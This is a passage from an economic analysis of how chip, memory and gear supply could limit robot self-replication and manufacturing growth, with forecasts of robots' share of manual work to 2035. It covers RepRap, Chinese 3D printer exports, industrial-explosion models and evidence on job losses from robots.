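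Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it depends heavily on better robots. They expect that after a couple more decades of progress, making lithography machines on the Moon will be no harder for robots than it is for people on Earth. People find it very hard, although the plan needs only basic lithography machines, not EUV ones. They also write that the 1980 study did not attempt full closure, which contradicts Freitas and Merkle's account of its chip plant.

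### RepRap's printed and imported parts

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started a much smaller project, RepRap, around 2004. *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (Bowyer, 2006) described RepRap as a general-purpose manufacturing device that could also reproduce itself. The machine is a desktop 3D printer that melts a plastic thread and deposits it in layers. In May 2008 one RepRap printed all but one of the plastic parts for a second, which then made the last part, a belt tensioner, for itself.

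The printer can't assemble its own parts, so people do. Bowyer took the idea from flowers, which depend on bees to reproduce and give them nectar in return. RepRap would reward its owner with useful objects. The first buyers of a complete set of parts printed on a RepRap paid with a case of beer, according to *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), a paper Bowyer co-wrote.

RepRap printed 48 percent of its own parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners made up 73 percent of all parts, and counting them lowers the printed share to 13 percent. The share by mass was also low. RepRap's second version, Mendel, weighed 7 kilograms and had 1.1 litres of printed parts. Even if these were solid plastic, they would weigh about 1.4 kilograms, or a fifth of the machine. Each kilogram of imported parts therefore went into at most about 1.25 kilograms of printer.

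The imported parts included the motors, electronics, threaded steel rods, bearings, drive belts and brass nozzle. Ordinary hardware shops sold nearly all of these except the motors and electronics. The materials for a Mendel cost about €350. The 48 percent figure comes from the thesis *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009), which estimated that design changes could raise the share to 67 percent, and that new tools to print resin, flexible plastic and a metal alloy that conducts electricity could raise it to 94 percent. Sells left making motors, heating elements and some of the electronics to the far future.

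RepRap spread quickly at first despite its low closure. Jones and colleagues estimate that there were four machines at the start of 2008 and about 4,500 two and a half years later, a doubling every three months. They couldn't tell how many had come from other RepRaps, because some people built similar printers from laser-cut or wooden parts. At 19 millilitres an hour, a Mendel could print the plastic parts for another Mendel in about 58 hours. If each owner had built one copy a week, four printers would have become 4,500 in less than 11 weeks.

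Most owners did not want to build more printers. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny fraction ever printed one, and that a mass-produced printer based on RepRap cost much less than a home-made copy. Factories can mould a plastic part in under a minute, while a printer may need hours. 최's *중국산 3D프린터 수출 급증, APEC도시 선전 10개월간 116.6% 늘어* reports that one factory in Shenzhen, China, now makes more than 100,000 printers a month. At that rate, the factory makes 4,500 in less than a day and a half.

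### Eight million printers a year

China exported 5.03 million 3D printers in 2025, up from about 535,000 in 2017, according to *China’s 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale*. Exports therefore doubled about every two and a half years. Most of the printers were desktop machines that print plastic, and the average export price was about $320.

China exported another 6.81 million 3D printers from January to October 2026, according to CCTV's *85.9%、681万台，出口量质齐升！3D打印产业“加速跑”开辟应用新空间* (2026). That is a yearly rate of 8.2 million, or about 160 times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expects makers to ship in 2026. CCTV also reports growth of 95 percent over the same months of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier total for 2025 because it would mean that nearly a third of that year's exports left China in the last two months. If 2025's exports were spread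 evenly over the year, growth was closer to 60 percent. The 6.81 million figure is easier to believe because *China exported 2.46 million 3D printers in four months* gives a similar monthly rate for the start of 2026.

A chip shortage is unlikely to limit these numbers. Many hobby printers of the 2010s ran on a microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of working memory, about a twelve-millionth of what Tesla plans for its AI5 chip. A basic printer also needs a driver chip for each of its four or five motors, a few power transistors and some sensors. Newer models add Wi-Fi, a camera and sometimes a processor like the one in a cheap phone. If a printer contains 50 semiconductor devices, 8.2 million printers use 410 million, or 0.04 percent of the trillion the industry ships each year. With 5 percent of world supply, printer makers could build a billion printers a year, compared with 33 million humanoids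 from the same share of mature chips.

Printer makers could still run short of a particular chip for a few months, as carmakers did. But a motor driver costs a few dollars at most, and engineers can redesign a simple circuit board around a different one fairly quickly. The machines most likely to be scarce are industrial printers that melt metal powder, usually with a laser. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) mentions reports that demand for these exceeds supply in the West, but does not attribute this to chips. Shipments of industrial printers, which cost more than $100,000, grew by 18 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while those of printers under $2,500 grew by 39 percent.

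### Speed, materials and finishing

Printers are already cheap enough for businesses to buy them by the thousand. *Formnext Asia Shenzhen 2026* cites an estimate that Chinese print farms, or workshops full of printers, had about 390,000 printers working in August 2026. Equipping a farm with 1,000 printers cost about $744,000 in 2024 and $149,000 in 2026. Large orders of printed goods sold for less than $15 a kilogram, and competitors could copy a successful product within days. At those prices, a farm is more likely to lack designs that people want to buy than to lack printers.

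Printing is also slow. 최 reports that a pair of shoes takes four hours to print and about six hours with finishing. A workshop that makes 3,000 pairs a month therefore needs at least 17 printers running day and night. Printing a billion pairs a year, or roughly 4 percent of the world's shoes, would take about 460,000 printers. China exports that many printers in three weeks, so the number of machines is a smaller obstacle than the two hours of finishing per pair. Finishing a billion pairs would take 2 billion hours a year, or the full-time work of about a million people if machines did none of it.

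Cheap printers also work mostly in plastic, which isn't strong or heat-resistant enough for many products. They can't make a motor's magnets or a steel bearing, and somebody has to assemble anything made of several materials. Printing is much more useful when it replaces many separate steps. CCTV describes a cooling part for an aircraft engine that took more than a month to make with moulds and joined pieces, but takes one day to print as a single piece.

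### Printed circuits and small chip plants

A printer can make some of its own electronics. The RepRap team reports on its website that it has printed circuits experimentally, but not chips. Commercial machines can print whole circuit boards with silver ink, but someone then has to attach ordinary chips.

Printing the chips is far harder because their features are so small. The finest details that Jones and colleagues had printed were gear teeth about 1.5 millimetres in size. Even a cheap microcontroller has features of a few hundred nanometres, thousands of times smaller. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) printed simple logic gates without semiconductors, using plastic filled with copper particles. When enough current flows through the plastic, it heats up and its resistance jumps, so it acts as a switch. These switches could turn a motor on or off, but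 they heat and cool too slowly for computing.

Small plants can make simple chips with more conventional methods. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, used second-hand equipment to build a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. The microcontroller in an old printer has about 2 million transistors in its program memory alone. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology has developed a production line of machines about 30 centimetres wide that process half-inch wafers. The wafers travel in sealed carriers, so the line needs no cleanroom. But each wafer has less than a five-hundredth of the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so the line suits small batches of special chips better than millions of cheap ones.

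The British companies Arm and Pragmatic came closer to what a printer needs. In 2021 they announced a 32-bit processor on a thin sheet of plastic, made with lithography but without a silicon wafer. It ran at up to 29 kilohertz. The old printer microcontroller, at 16 megahertz, is about 550 times faster. Pragmatic and other researchers reached 60 kilohertz in 2024.

A printer would run much more slowly on the slower chip. RepRap's print head typically moves at 50 millimetres a second. If its motor takes 80 steps per millimetre, the controller has to send 4,000 signals a second. A 16-megahertz chip has 4,000 clock cycles to work out each signal, and a 29-kilohertz chip has only about 7. If the software needs 1,000 cycles per step, the slower chip could move the head at just 0.36 millimetres a second. A part that takes an hour on an ordinary RepRap would take nearly six days.

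Designers could get around this with simpler circuits that only control motors. Automatic machine tools are older than chips. In 1952, MIT demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions on punched tape, using vacuum tubes and relays instead of a microprocessor. A workshop could probably build a printer controller this way, but it would be large, use a lot of power and cost far more than a microcontroller, which sells for a few dollars.

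### Dependence on chip factories

Chips therefore have almost no effect on how many printers people can buy, but they keep printers dependent on the rest of industry. Motors, bearings, steel rods and plastic do the same, although Jones and colleagues note that people could make one common plastic at home from starch. Very few owners have any reason to mind, because independence would be valuable mainly on the Moon or in a country cut off from trade.

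Even there, a stockpile would last a long time because chips are so light. If the chips in a 7-kilogram printer weigh 10 grams, one kilogram of chips is enough for 100 printers. A workshop that made everything else could start with 1,000 printers, double their number every year for five years and use only 310 kilograms of chips. Ten years of doubling would take about 10 tonnes of chips and produce a million printers, fewer than China now exports in two months.

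## Robots that build robots, and the chip factories they would need

A robot that could do all manual work could help build chip factories, which no 3D printer can do. Some researchers therefore expect hardware limits to fade once robots make robots, because each batch would help make the next. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that with today's machines and plentiful, cheap AI to control them, the number of robots in the world could at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

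### A first doubling in about a year

Davidson and Hadshar reach their estimate by two routes. One compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. If a $1 billion factory could make $1 billion worth of new factory each year, the total would double in a year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. The note prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts all private plant and equipment in the US at about $27 trillion. The slip doesn't affect the result:

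$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

Forethought then adjusts this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio leaves out the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of new equipment. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The adjusted estimate is about a year or less. Its main weakness is that most factories don't make equipment for new factories. Much of American manufacturing produces food, medicines and fuel, in plants that can't make machine tools.

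The other route is to calculate how soon a robot could earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock works three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes it is also twice as productive, so it earns $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

However, $100,000 is too low a price for a robot whose makers have to keep building new factories. A robot maker today can spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of factories has to double every *T* years, the robots must pay for the new ones within *T* years. Let *f* be the share of the $100,000 that goes on factories. The robot then breaks even when

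$$240{,}000 \, T = 100{,}000 \left[(1-f) + f \times \frac{10}{T}\right]$$

If *f* is 20 percent, *T* is about 1.1 years, and even if *f* is 100 percent, *T* is only 2 years. Building factories quickly costs even more, so Forethought estimates one to two years. It then roughly halves this estimate, because AI would replace the people who now design robots and manage production. Forethought gives this route less weight than the other.

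Both routes are measured in money and leave out the supply of parts. A robot that has earned $100,000 can buy a copy of itself only if somebody has the chips to build one. Forethought doesn't treat chips separately, although it warns that growth would slow if some other kind of equipment fell in price more slowly than robots. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine the raw materials for chip factories, build the factories and run them, so the group expects robot labour to raise chip production too.

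Robots also wear out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, derive the condition for humanoids to multiply through their own work:

$$\frac{r}{\delta} \, e^{Ka} > 1$$

Here *r* is the number of robots each robot builds per year when few are in use, and *δ* is the share that retire each year. The exponential term describes how each robot's productivity changes as the number in use, *a*, grows. If productivity stays the same and robots last three years, each one has to build a third of a robot a year to replace those that retire, and about one a year for the total to double annually. The model leaves out supply chains, so a chip shortage would appear only as a lower *r*.

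### How learning shortens later doublings

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Forethought assumes that when robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. For the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production, and Forethought expects robot costs to halve after one to five. The table shows how long it would take to multiply the number of robots by 512, or nine doublings, if the first doubling takes a year.

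| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 9 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 3 | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Forethought thinks doublings could eventually take weeks or even days, since populations of fruit flies can double in days.

Chips have by far the steepest learning curve in Forethought's data, with costs halving after only 0.2 doublings. But the underlying study measured those doublings in cumulative research spending, not the number of chips made. The figure also reflects the shrinking of transistors, which gives more computing from each wafer. Chip factories have become more expensive, as TSMC's costs per wafer of capacity show. Learning therefore reduces the wafer area each robot needs, but it doesn't make new chip factories quicker to build.

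### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up* assumes that costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling, which halves them after about 3.1 doublings. A $100,000 robot would then cost

$$100{,}000 \times 0.8^{10} \approx \$10{,}700$$

after ten doublings, when production had grown from 10,000 a year to about 10 million. If such a robot worked continuously for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year at these prices.

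Todd thinks car factories could supply the robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms. If converted car plants were half as efficient at making robots, measured by weight, they could make about 840 million 80-kilogram robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that the plants might reach that rate in under five years. Without them, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. However, Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones.

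Todd names a sensor as a possible bottleneck but does not mention chip supply, and assumes that computing will be cheap. Running a robot's AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the cost would fall to about a cent an hour within six years. One reader replied that factories more often stop because they lack materials, such as memory chips.

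Weight is a particularly poor guide to the number of chips. A humanoid weighs about a twentieth as much as a car but contains roughly as many chips. If carmakers stopped making cars, the chips this freed would supply perhaps 90 million robots a year, not a billion. A billion robots with 72 GB of memory each would also need almost twice the world's 2026 memory output, and a converted car plant can't make memory chips.

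### Chips in a model of the whole economy

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses a more thorough method and also finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder starts from US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, for example how much steel goes into machinery and how much machinery goes into steel mills. A model can then calculate how fast all the industries could grow together if robots and AI did all the work. Allowing for construction delays and wear, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* finds doubling times of 9 months to 1.2 years. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take about 20 months.

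Robots and computing are a small part of this economy. If both cost ten times as much as Binder expects, output would still double in just over two years. In a discussion of the model, one reader suggested that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle. Binder doubted it, because chip factories are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and the industry could compensate for long construction times by building more factories at once. But he had not examined chips in detail, and he accepted that the problem might not show in the tables because they group chips into a larger category. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, energy is the industry that most limits growth with current technology.

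These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so Binder expects total economic output to take several years to double at first. Over those years, robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions. Chips become a problem at about that level if robot makers can get only 5 percent of world supply.

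### How long robots could double every year

Chip supply grows much more slowly than the yearly doubling in these forecasts. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the US, puts growth in world capacity at 7 percent a year, and at 14 percent for advanced chips. Han (2026) reports in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* that about 89 chip factories, or 18 a year, are planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030.

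Spending on chipmaking equipment is growing faster than capacity. Chipmakers will spend 31 percent more on equipment for standard 300-millimetre wafers in 2026, and the total should reach $227 billion by 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). But SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, expects memory capacity to rise only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027, even though memory makers are spending 29 percent more on equipment in 2026. Part of the money goes to converting existing lines to newer, more complex chips. These store more data per wafer, so memory output in gigabytes grows faster, by between 10 and 20 percent a year.

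Suppose robots start to build one another when output is a million a year, and output then doubles annually. If the production ceiling set by memory is *C* million robots a year and memory supply multiplies by *g* each year, robots reach the ceiling after

$$t = \frac{\ln C}{\ln (2/g)} \text{ years}$$

If each robot uses 72 GB of memory, 5 percent of 2026 memory output would be enough for 28 million robots, 20 percent for 112 million, and all of it for 560 million. The table shows how many years it would take for memory to run short.

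| Growth in memory supply | Robots get 5% | Robots get 20% | Robots get all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 5.3 | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| 15% a year | 6.0 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| 30% a year | 7.7 | 11.0 | 14.7 |

If memory production grew 15 percent a year and robots received 5 percent of it, output would reach about 65 million robots a year before memory limited it. Output would then double every five years instead of every year. If learning shortened the early doublings, with costs halving every three doublings, robot production would reach the memory limit sooner, in just over four years.

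### What robots and AI could speed up in a chip factory

Memory supply could grow faster than 15 percent if robots and AI sped up the building of chip factories, but the Samsung engineer expects only a small improvement. The engineer estimates that even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoids were available, growth in advanced chip capacity would rise from 14 percent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two to three years. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over 4 years instead of 5.3. The engineer has worked on AI in chip factories for more than three years but calls the estimate a guess.

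Construction has the most room for improvement. AI could plan a site and its deliveries, and robots could work through the night. Concrete would still need about a month to reach full strength, but that is a small part of the 38 months a large chip plant takes to build in the United States, or even the 20 months in Taiwan.

Chipmaking tools are harder to speed up. An EUV lithography machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the chip factory. Its parts come from specialised suppliers, who would all have to expand too. The engineer would be persuaded that AI could greatly speed up chip production if it helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML already plans to reach about 110 in 2028 without help from humanoids, so tool supply seems to respond to demand more than the engineer's estimate suggests.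 But even that rate is far from enough to double the number of machines in use every year. If 300 were in use at the end of 2025, there would be about 450 by the start of 2028, and another 110 would increase the total by 24 percent.

A new production process needs tuning until enough of its chips work, which usually takes one to two years for the most advanced chips. Wafers go through thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. AI can find the cause of a defect much faster than people can, but engineers still have to run more wafers to test each fix. At three months per run, six rounds of testing take 18 months even if the analysis takes no time. Better-chosen experiments could save more time than faster analysis. If AI tested many settings in each round and needed only three rounds, tuning would take nine months. Copying a process that already works elsewhere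 should also take fewer rounds.

Extra labour would make the least difference once the plant is running. Machines already move and process the wafers in advanced factories, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. Robots have begun to help. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* describes robot dogs that make inspection rounds, which leaves technicians more time for repairs. The Samsung engineer expects that even perfectly reliable humanoids would raise output by less than 1 percent. They would also do little to shorten the three to four months it takes to make a chip. Wafers spend part of that time waiting for machines, but keeping machines idle to avoid queues would reduce the factory's output.

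### Simpler chips and differently shaped robots

Robot makers could also avoid the parts of the chip industry that are slowest to expand. In the discussion of Binder's model, another reader suggested that EUV production might be hard to expand quickly but that production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand. If each robot used four processors from an older line instead of one from a 3-nanometre line, 10 million robots would need 400,000 wafers a year, or about 33,000 a month, at 100 good processors per wafer. One large factory could make that many without EUV machines. The robots would use more power. They would also still need memory, but Chinese manufacturers already make DRAM without EUV.

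Robots in factories and mines don't need to look like people. Binder expects most of them to be robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, with tools mounted on the machine instead of held in a hand. An industrial robot contains about a tenth as many chips as a humanoid, so the same supply of mature chips would be enough for about ten times as many robots. Redesigning the factories would also help. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* considers removing equipment that exists only for human workers and building cheaper machines that don't last as long.

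Robot makers might also get more than 5 percent of the memory supply. In Binder's model, a server with eight AI processors replaces 130 workers who each cost $70,000 a year, so its work is worth $9.1 million a year. Its 640 GB of high-bandwidth memory takes as much manufacturing capacity as 2,560 GB of ordinary memory, so that work is worth about $3,600 a year per gigabyte of ordinary memory. For a robot with 72 GB that replaces four such workers, the figure is about $3,900. Robot makers could therefore bid about as much for memory as data centres, although they would also have to pay for the rest of the robot. Going from 5 to 20 percent of supply would delay the shortage by two and a half years at 15 percent growth.

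Some readers of Forethought's note considered its estimate far too slow, because a superintelligent AI might learn much more from each doubling than human engineers have. Others doubt that machines can ever run the whole supply chain. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that AI systems could soon run factories, mines and chip plants without people, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this might never happen. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Chipmaking depends heavily on it, so chip plants may be among the last factories to run without people.

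### Building chip factories before robots need them

Binder is right that an industry can double every year even if its factories take several years to build, but it has to start on them very early. If a factory takes *L* years to reach full output, the factories under construction at any time need a combined capacity of

$$2^L - 1$$

times the capacity already running. That is 7 times existing capacity if *L* is three years and 31 times if *L* is five. For a robot factory that takes six months, it is only 0.4 times. Chipmakers have nothing like that much capacity under construction, so no amount of robot labour could make chip output double in the first few years.

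The length of any delay depends on when chipmakers start to expand. Suppose robot output again doubles every year from a million and robot makers get 5 percent of the memory supply. The total memory supply grows by 15 percent a year until five years after chipmakers commit to a huge expansion, then doubles every year. The table shows how far robot production would fall behind its original schedule.

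| Chipmakers commit | 72 GB per robot | 200 GB per robot |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as robots start building robots | No delay | 8 months |
| Three years later | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |

The calculation optimistically assumes that chip output can eventually double every year. If chip output could grow by only 50 percent a year, robot output would slow to the same rate once it reached the limit set by chip supply, and would take 1.7 years to double.

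A three-year wait is realistic, since TSMC's yearly investment took about that long to pass its previous peak after the AI boom began. Robot makers could shorten the wait by paying for chip capacity in advance, as data-centre companies now do.

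## From robots built to jobs displaced

Estimating how many jobs are displaced from the number of robots built requires assumptions about how long robots last, how many hours they run and how fast they work compared with a person. Robots would do 1 percent of the world's manual work at the end of 2035 under a cautious set of assumptions and 24 percent under an aggressive set.

### Robots in use now

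The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots in use at a record 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The total was almost 5.08 million, and factories installed 603,000 during the year, according to DC News' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*. If about 4.66 million were in use a year earlier, factories must have retired about 180,000, or 4 percent of them. The federation assumes that a robot works for 12 years rather than counting scrapped machines, so its retirements for 2025 are roughly the robots that factories installed in 2013. Retirements stay low while an industry grows, because the oldest machines come from years when factories bought far fewer.

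The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). Its total leaves out mobile robots in warehouses. Amazon alone has deployed more than a million robots, according to El Cronista's *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones que ya eligió a sus acciones*.

Makers sold only about 7,000 humanoid robots for industrial and professional use in 2025, DC News reports, and customers bought many of those to collect training data for AI models. Carmakers that are testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten.

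### Two paths to 2035

The number of robots in use at the end of a year is

$$N_t = N_{t-1} + Q_t - R_t$$

where *Q* is the year's output and *R* the number that retire. A worker-equivalent is the amount of robot work that equals one full-time person's output. The number of worker-equivalents is

$$W = N \times \frac{h}{H} \times s$$

where *h* is the hours a robot works in a year, *H* the hours a full-time worker works, and *s* the robot's speed relative to a person, after allowing for mistakes. Dividing *W* by the number of manual workers gives the robots' share of manual work.

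The low path uses Goldman Sachs's forecast from August 2026. The bank expects makers to ship 75,000 humanoids in 2026, 890,445 in 2030 and 6.5 million in 2035, El Cronista reports. The high path uses a rate of 10 million a year by the end of 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a sudden leap in robots' abilities. Their forecast stops there, so the high path uses Goldman's growth rate for the following five years.

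| Assumption | Low path | High path |
|---|---|---|
| Output to 2030 | Grows 86% a year from 75,000 in 2026 | Climbs steadily from a rate of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million at the end of 2030 |
| Growth in output, 2031–2035 | 49% a year | 49% a year |
| Working life | 5 years | 5 years |
| Robots doing useful work | All | All |
| Hours a year | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Speed relative to a person | 50% | 100% |
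| Worker-equivalents per robot | 1 | 3 |
| Manual workers in the world | 2 billion | 2 billion |

This estimate assumes that a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year, so each robot works the equivalent of two or three shifts. The five-year lifespan is a guess, because nobody knows how long a humanoid in heavy use will last. The estimate of the number of manual workers is also rough. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, and physical tasks take up 46 percent of working hours in the United States. The share is higher in poorer countries, where more people farm and build by hand.

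Speed is the least certain assumption. One estimate puts today's humanoids at about a fifth of a human worker's speed, so even the low path assumes a large improvement. The Tribune's *AI robotics may need 10 million hours of interaction data* describes October research from Goldman that explains part of the gap. Robots don't perceive depth accurately enough for millimetre-level work, so they repeat movements by trial and error, and their processors are too slow for fast handling. The research estimates that robots need 10 million hours of good interaction data to become generally useful in production. A fleet of 2,500 robots would collect that much in a year if each recorded 4,000 hours, so data quality may be a bigger obstacle than quantity.

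| | Low path, 2030 | Low path, 2035 | High path, 2030 | High path, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built during the year | 890,000 | 6.5 million | 5.6 million | 60 million |
| In use at the end of the year | 1.8 million | 17 million | 7.7 million | 158 million |
| Worker-equivalents | 1.8 million | 17 million | 23 million | 475 million |
| Share of manual work | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 24% |

Robots do 28 times as much work in 2035 on the high path as on the low path. The high path has about nine times as many robots, and each does about three times as much. How long robots last matters much less. If they lasted three years instead of five, there would be 19 percent fewer in use at the end of 2035 on either path, because most of them would be less than three years old.

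Denain and Rivière estimate from past demand shocks that as many as 30 million robots a year could be built at the end of 2030. Starting from that rate would triple the high path, to about 70 percent of manual work in 2035. Forethought's assumptions about hours and productivity imply that each robot does the work of six people, which would double the high path with the same number of robots.

World averages also don't show which countries get the robots. The United States installed 6.4 percent of the world's industrial robots in 2025. The employment figures in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) add up to about 44 million Americans in seven mostly manual groups of occupations, though the data leave out some jobs. If the country also got 6.4 percent of humanoids, those robots would do the work of 2.5 percent of these people in 2035 on the low path and 69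 percent on the high path. Employers in rich countries have the most to gain from replacing expensive labour, so robots could transform work in the United States while having little effect on it in India.

Executives seem to expect faster change than the low path allows. In *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, 龙 reports that about 40 percent of executives in a Goldman survey thought general-purpose robots would automate at least a tenth of their company's workflows within three to five years. If all companies did that by 2031, they would need many times more robots than Goldman expects makers to build.

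### How a bottleneck delays the forecast

Suppose output doubles every *T* months and a scarce part divides it by *k* without changing its growth rate. Output at time *t* is then

$$\frac{Q_0 \, 2^{t/T}}{k} = Q_0 \, 2^{(t \,-\, T\log_2 k)/T}$$

This is the original curve, shifted later by $T \log_2 k$. If output doubles every nine months, halving it delays the curve by nine months. The table compares this case with a doubling time of 21 months, or growth of 49 percent a year.

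| Output divided by | Delay if output doubles every 9 months | Delay if output doubles every 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 months | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 18 months | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |

The same shortage therefore causes a shorter delay when production is growing quickly. In a fast-growing industry, losing 90 percent of output moves a forecast from 2030 to the middle of 2032. Growth in the number of robots in use is delayed by the same amount of time if the shortage has affected production from the start. If the shortage begins later, the number in use falls behind more gradually, because existing robots keep working.

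A fixed ceiling on production is much worse. If makers can never build more than *C* robots a year and each lasts *L* years, the number in use can never exceed *C × L*. Suppose production on the high path stopped growing at the end of 2030, at 10 million robots a year. Robots would do 5 percent of the world's manual work by August 2033, only ten months later than without the ceiling. But if each robot lasted five years, there could never be more than 50 million in use, enough for 7.5 percent of the work. They would never do 10 percent, which they would otherwise reach in early 2034. A forecast that ends in 2033 can therefore miss most of the effect a shortage would have by 2040.

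### Gears and memory on the two paths

If reducer production never grew, the low path would hit the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year around 2029, and there would never be more than 2.5 million in use. But Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, enough for 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year, so gears shouldn't delay the low path before 2030. Building the 6.5 million robots of 2035 would take 13 times today's reducer supply. After a fourfold increase by 2030, supply would need to grow 27 percent a year to reach that level.

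A gear shortage can lower the high path far more, because that path assumes that a surge in demand makes gear makers expand about twentyfold by 2030. If they only carried out their existing plans, robot output at the end of 2030 would be 3.3 to 6.7 times lower. Even if gear production then grew as fast as the path requires, robots would do 4 to 7 percent of manual work in 2035 instead of 24 percent.

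If robot makers get 5 percent of the world's memory supply and that supply grows 15 percent a year, the low path never comes close to the limit, even at 200 GB per robot. On the high path, memory would run short in about 2037 at 72 GB per robot and in mid-2033 at 200 GB. In the 200 GB case, the shortage would leave 122 million robots in use at the end of 2035 instead of 158 million. They would do 18 percent of manual work, reaching that level seven or eight months later than they would have without the shortage.

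In the last column of the next table, the only changed assumption is that robot output doubles every year after 2030, as forecasts of robots building robots suggest. The entries show how far behind schedule the number of robots in use would be at the end of 2035.

| Limit | Low path | High path | High path with yearly doubling after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducer makers follow existing plans to 2030, then keep pace with robots | None to 2030 | 3 to 5 years | 1.7 to 2.7 years |
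| 5% of memory, 72 GB per robot | None | None | 8 months |
| 5% of memory, 200 GB per robot | None | 7 to 8 months | 1 year 9 months |

In the most extreme case, robots with 200 GB would do 20 percent of manual work at the end of 2035 instead of 67 percent. The same shortage amounts to a delay of 21 months. The gap is so large because output doubles every year, so most of the growth happens in the last 21 months.

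Memory is unlikely to limit the number of jobs lost by 2035. It matters only if robots become able to do most manual work within a couple of years, gear makers expand twentyfold, and robots turn out to need much more memory than they have today.

### Why a worker-equivalent is not a lost job

Some robot work replaces nobody. A robot dog that inspects a plant every hour of the night may do rounds that nobody was ever paid to do, and a farm that can't find pickers loses no jobs when a robot picks the fruit. Robots also take over tasks rather than whole jobs. If a robot does a fifth of the work of five hotel cleaners, it does one worker-equivalent of work, but the hotel may keep all five and clean the rooms more often, or keep four.

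A factory that cuts its costs with robots can lower its prices, sell more, and hire people for the work the robots can't do. Its competitors may lose customers and lay people off, so jobs can disappear from a company that has no robots.

Whether employers have to fire anyone depends on how quickly the robots arrive. If people work for about 40 years, around 2.5 percent of manual workers, or 50 million people, retire each year. The low path adds less than 6 million worker-equivalents in any year to 2035, so employers could absorb them all by not replacing some of the people who leave. Annual additions on the high path first exceed 50 million in 2032 and reach about 164 million in 2035. Even without layoffs, employers that stop hiring harm the young people who would have taken those jobs, and layoff figures don't include that harm.

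### Jobs lost per industrial robot

The best evidence on actual job losses comes from older industrial robots, mostly arms that weld, paint and move parts. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied the United States from 1990 to 2007 in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and estimated how exposed each was to robots:

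$$\text{exposure} = \sum_i \left(\text{share of local workers in industry } i\right) \times \left(\text{robots added per 1,000 workers in industry } i\right)$$

A town full of car plants is much more exposed to robots than a town of insurance offices. American carmakers might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict adoption in America. They also controlled for Chinese imports and other causes of decline.

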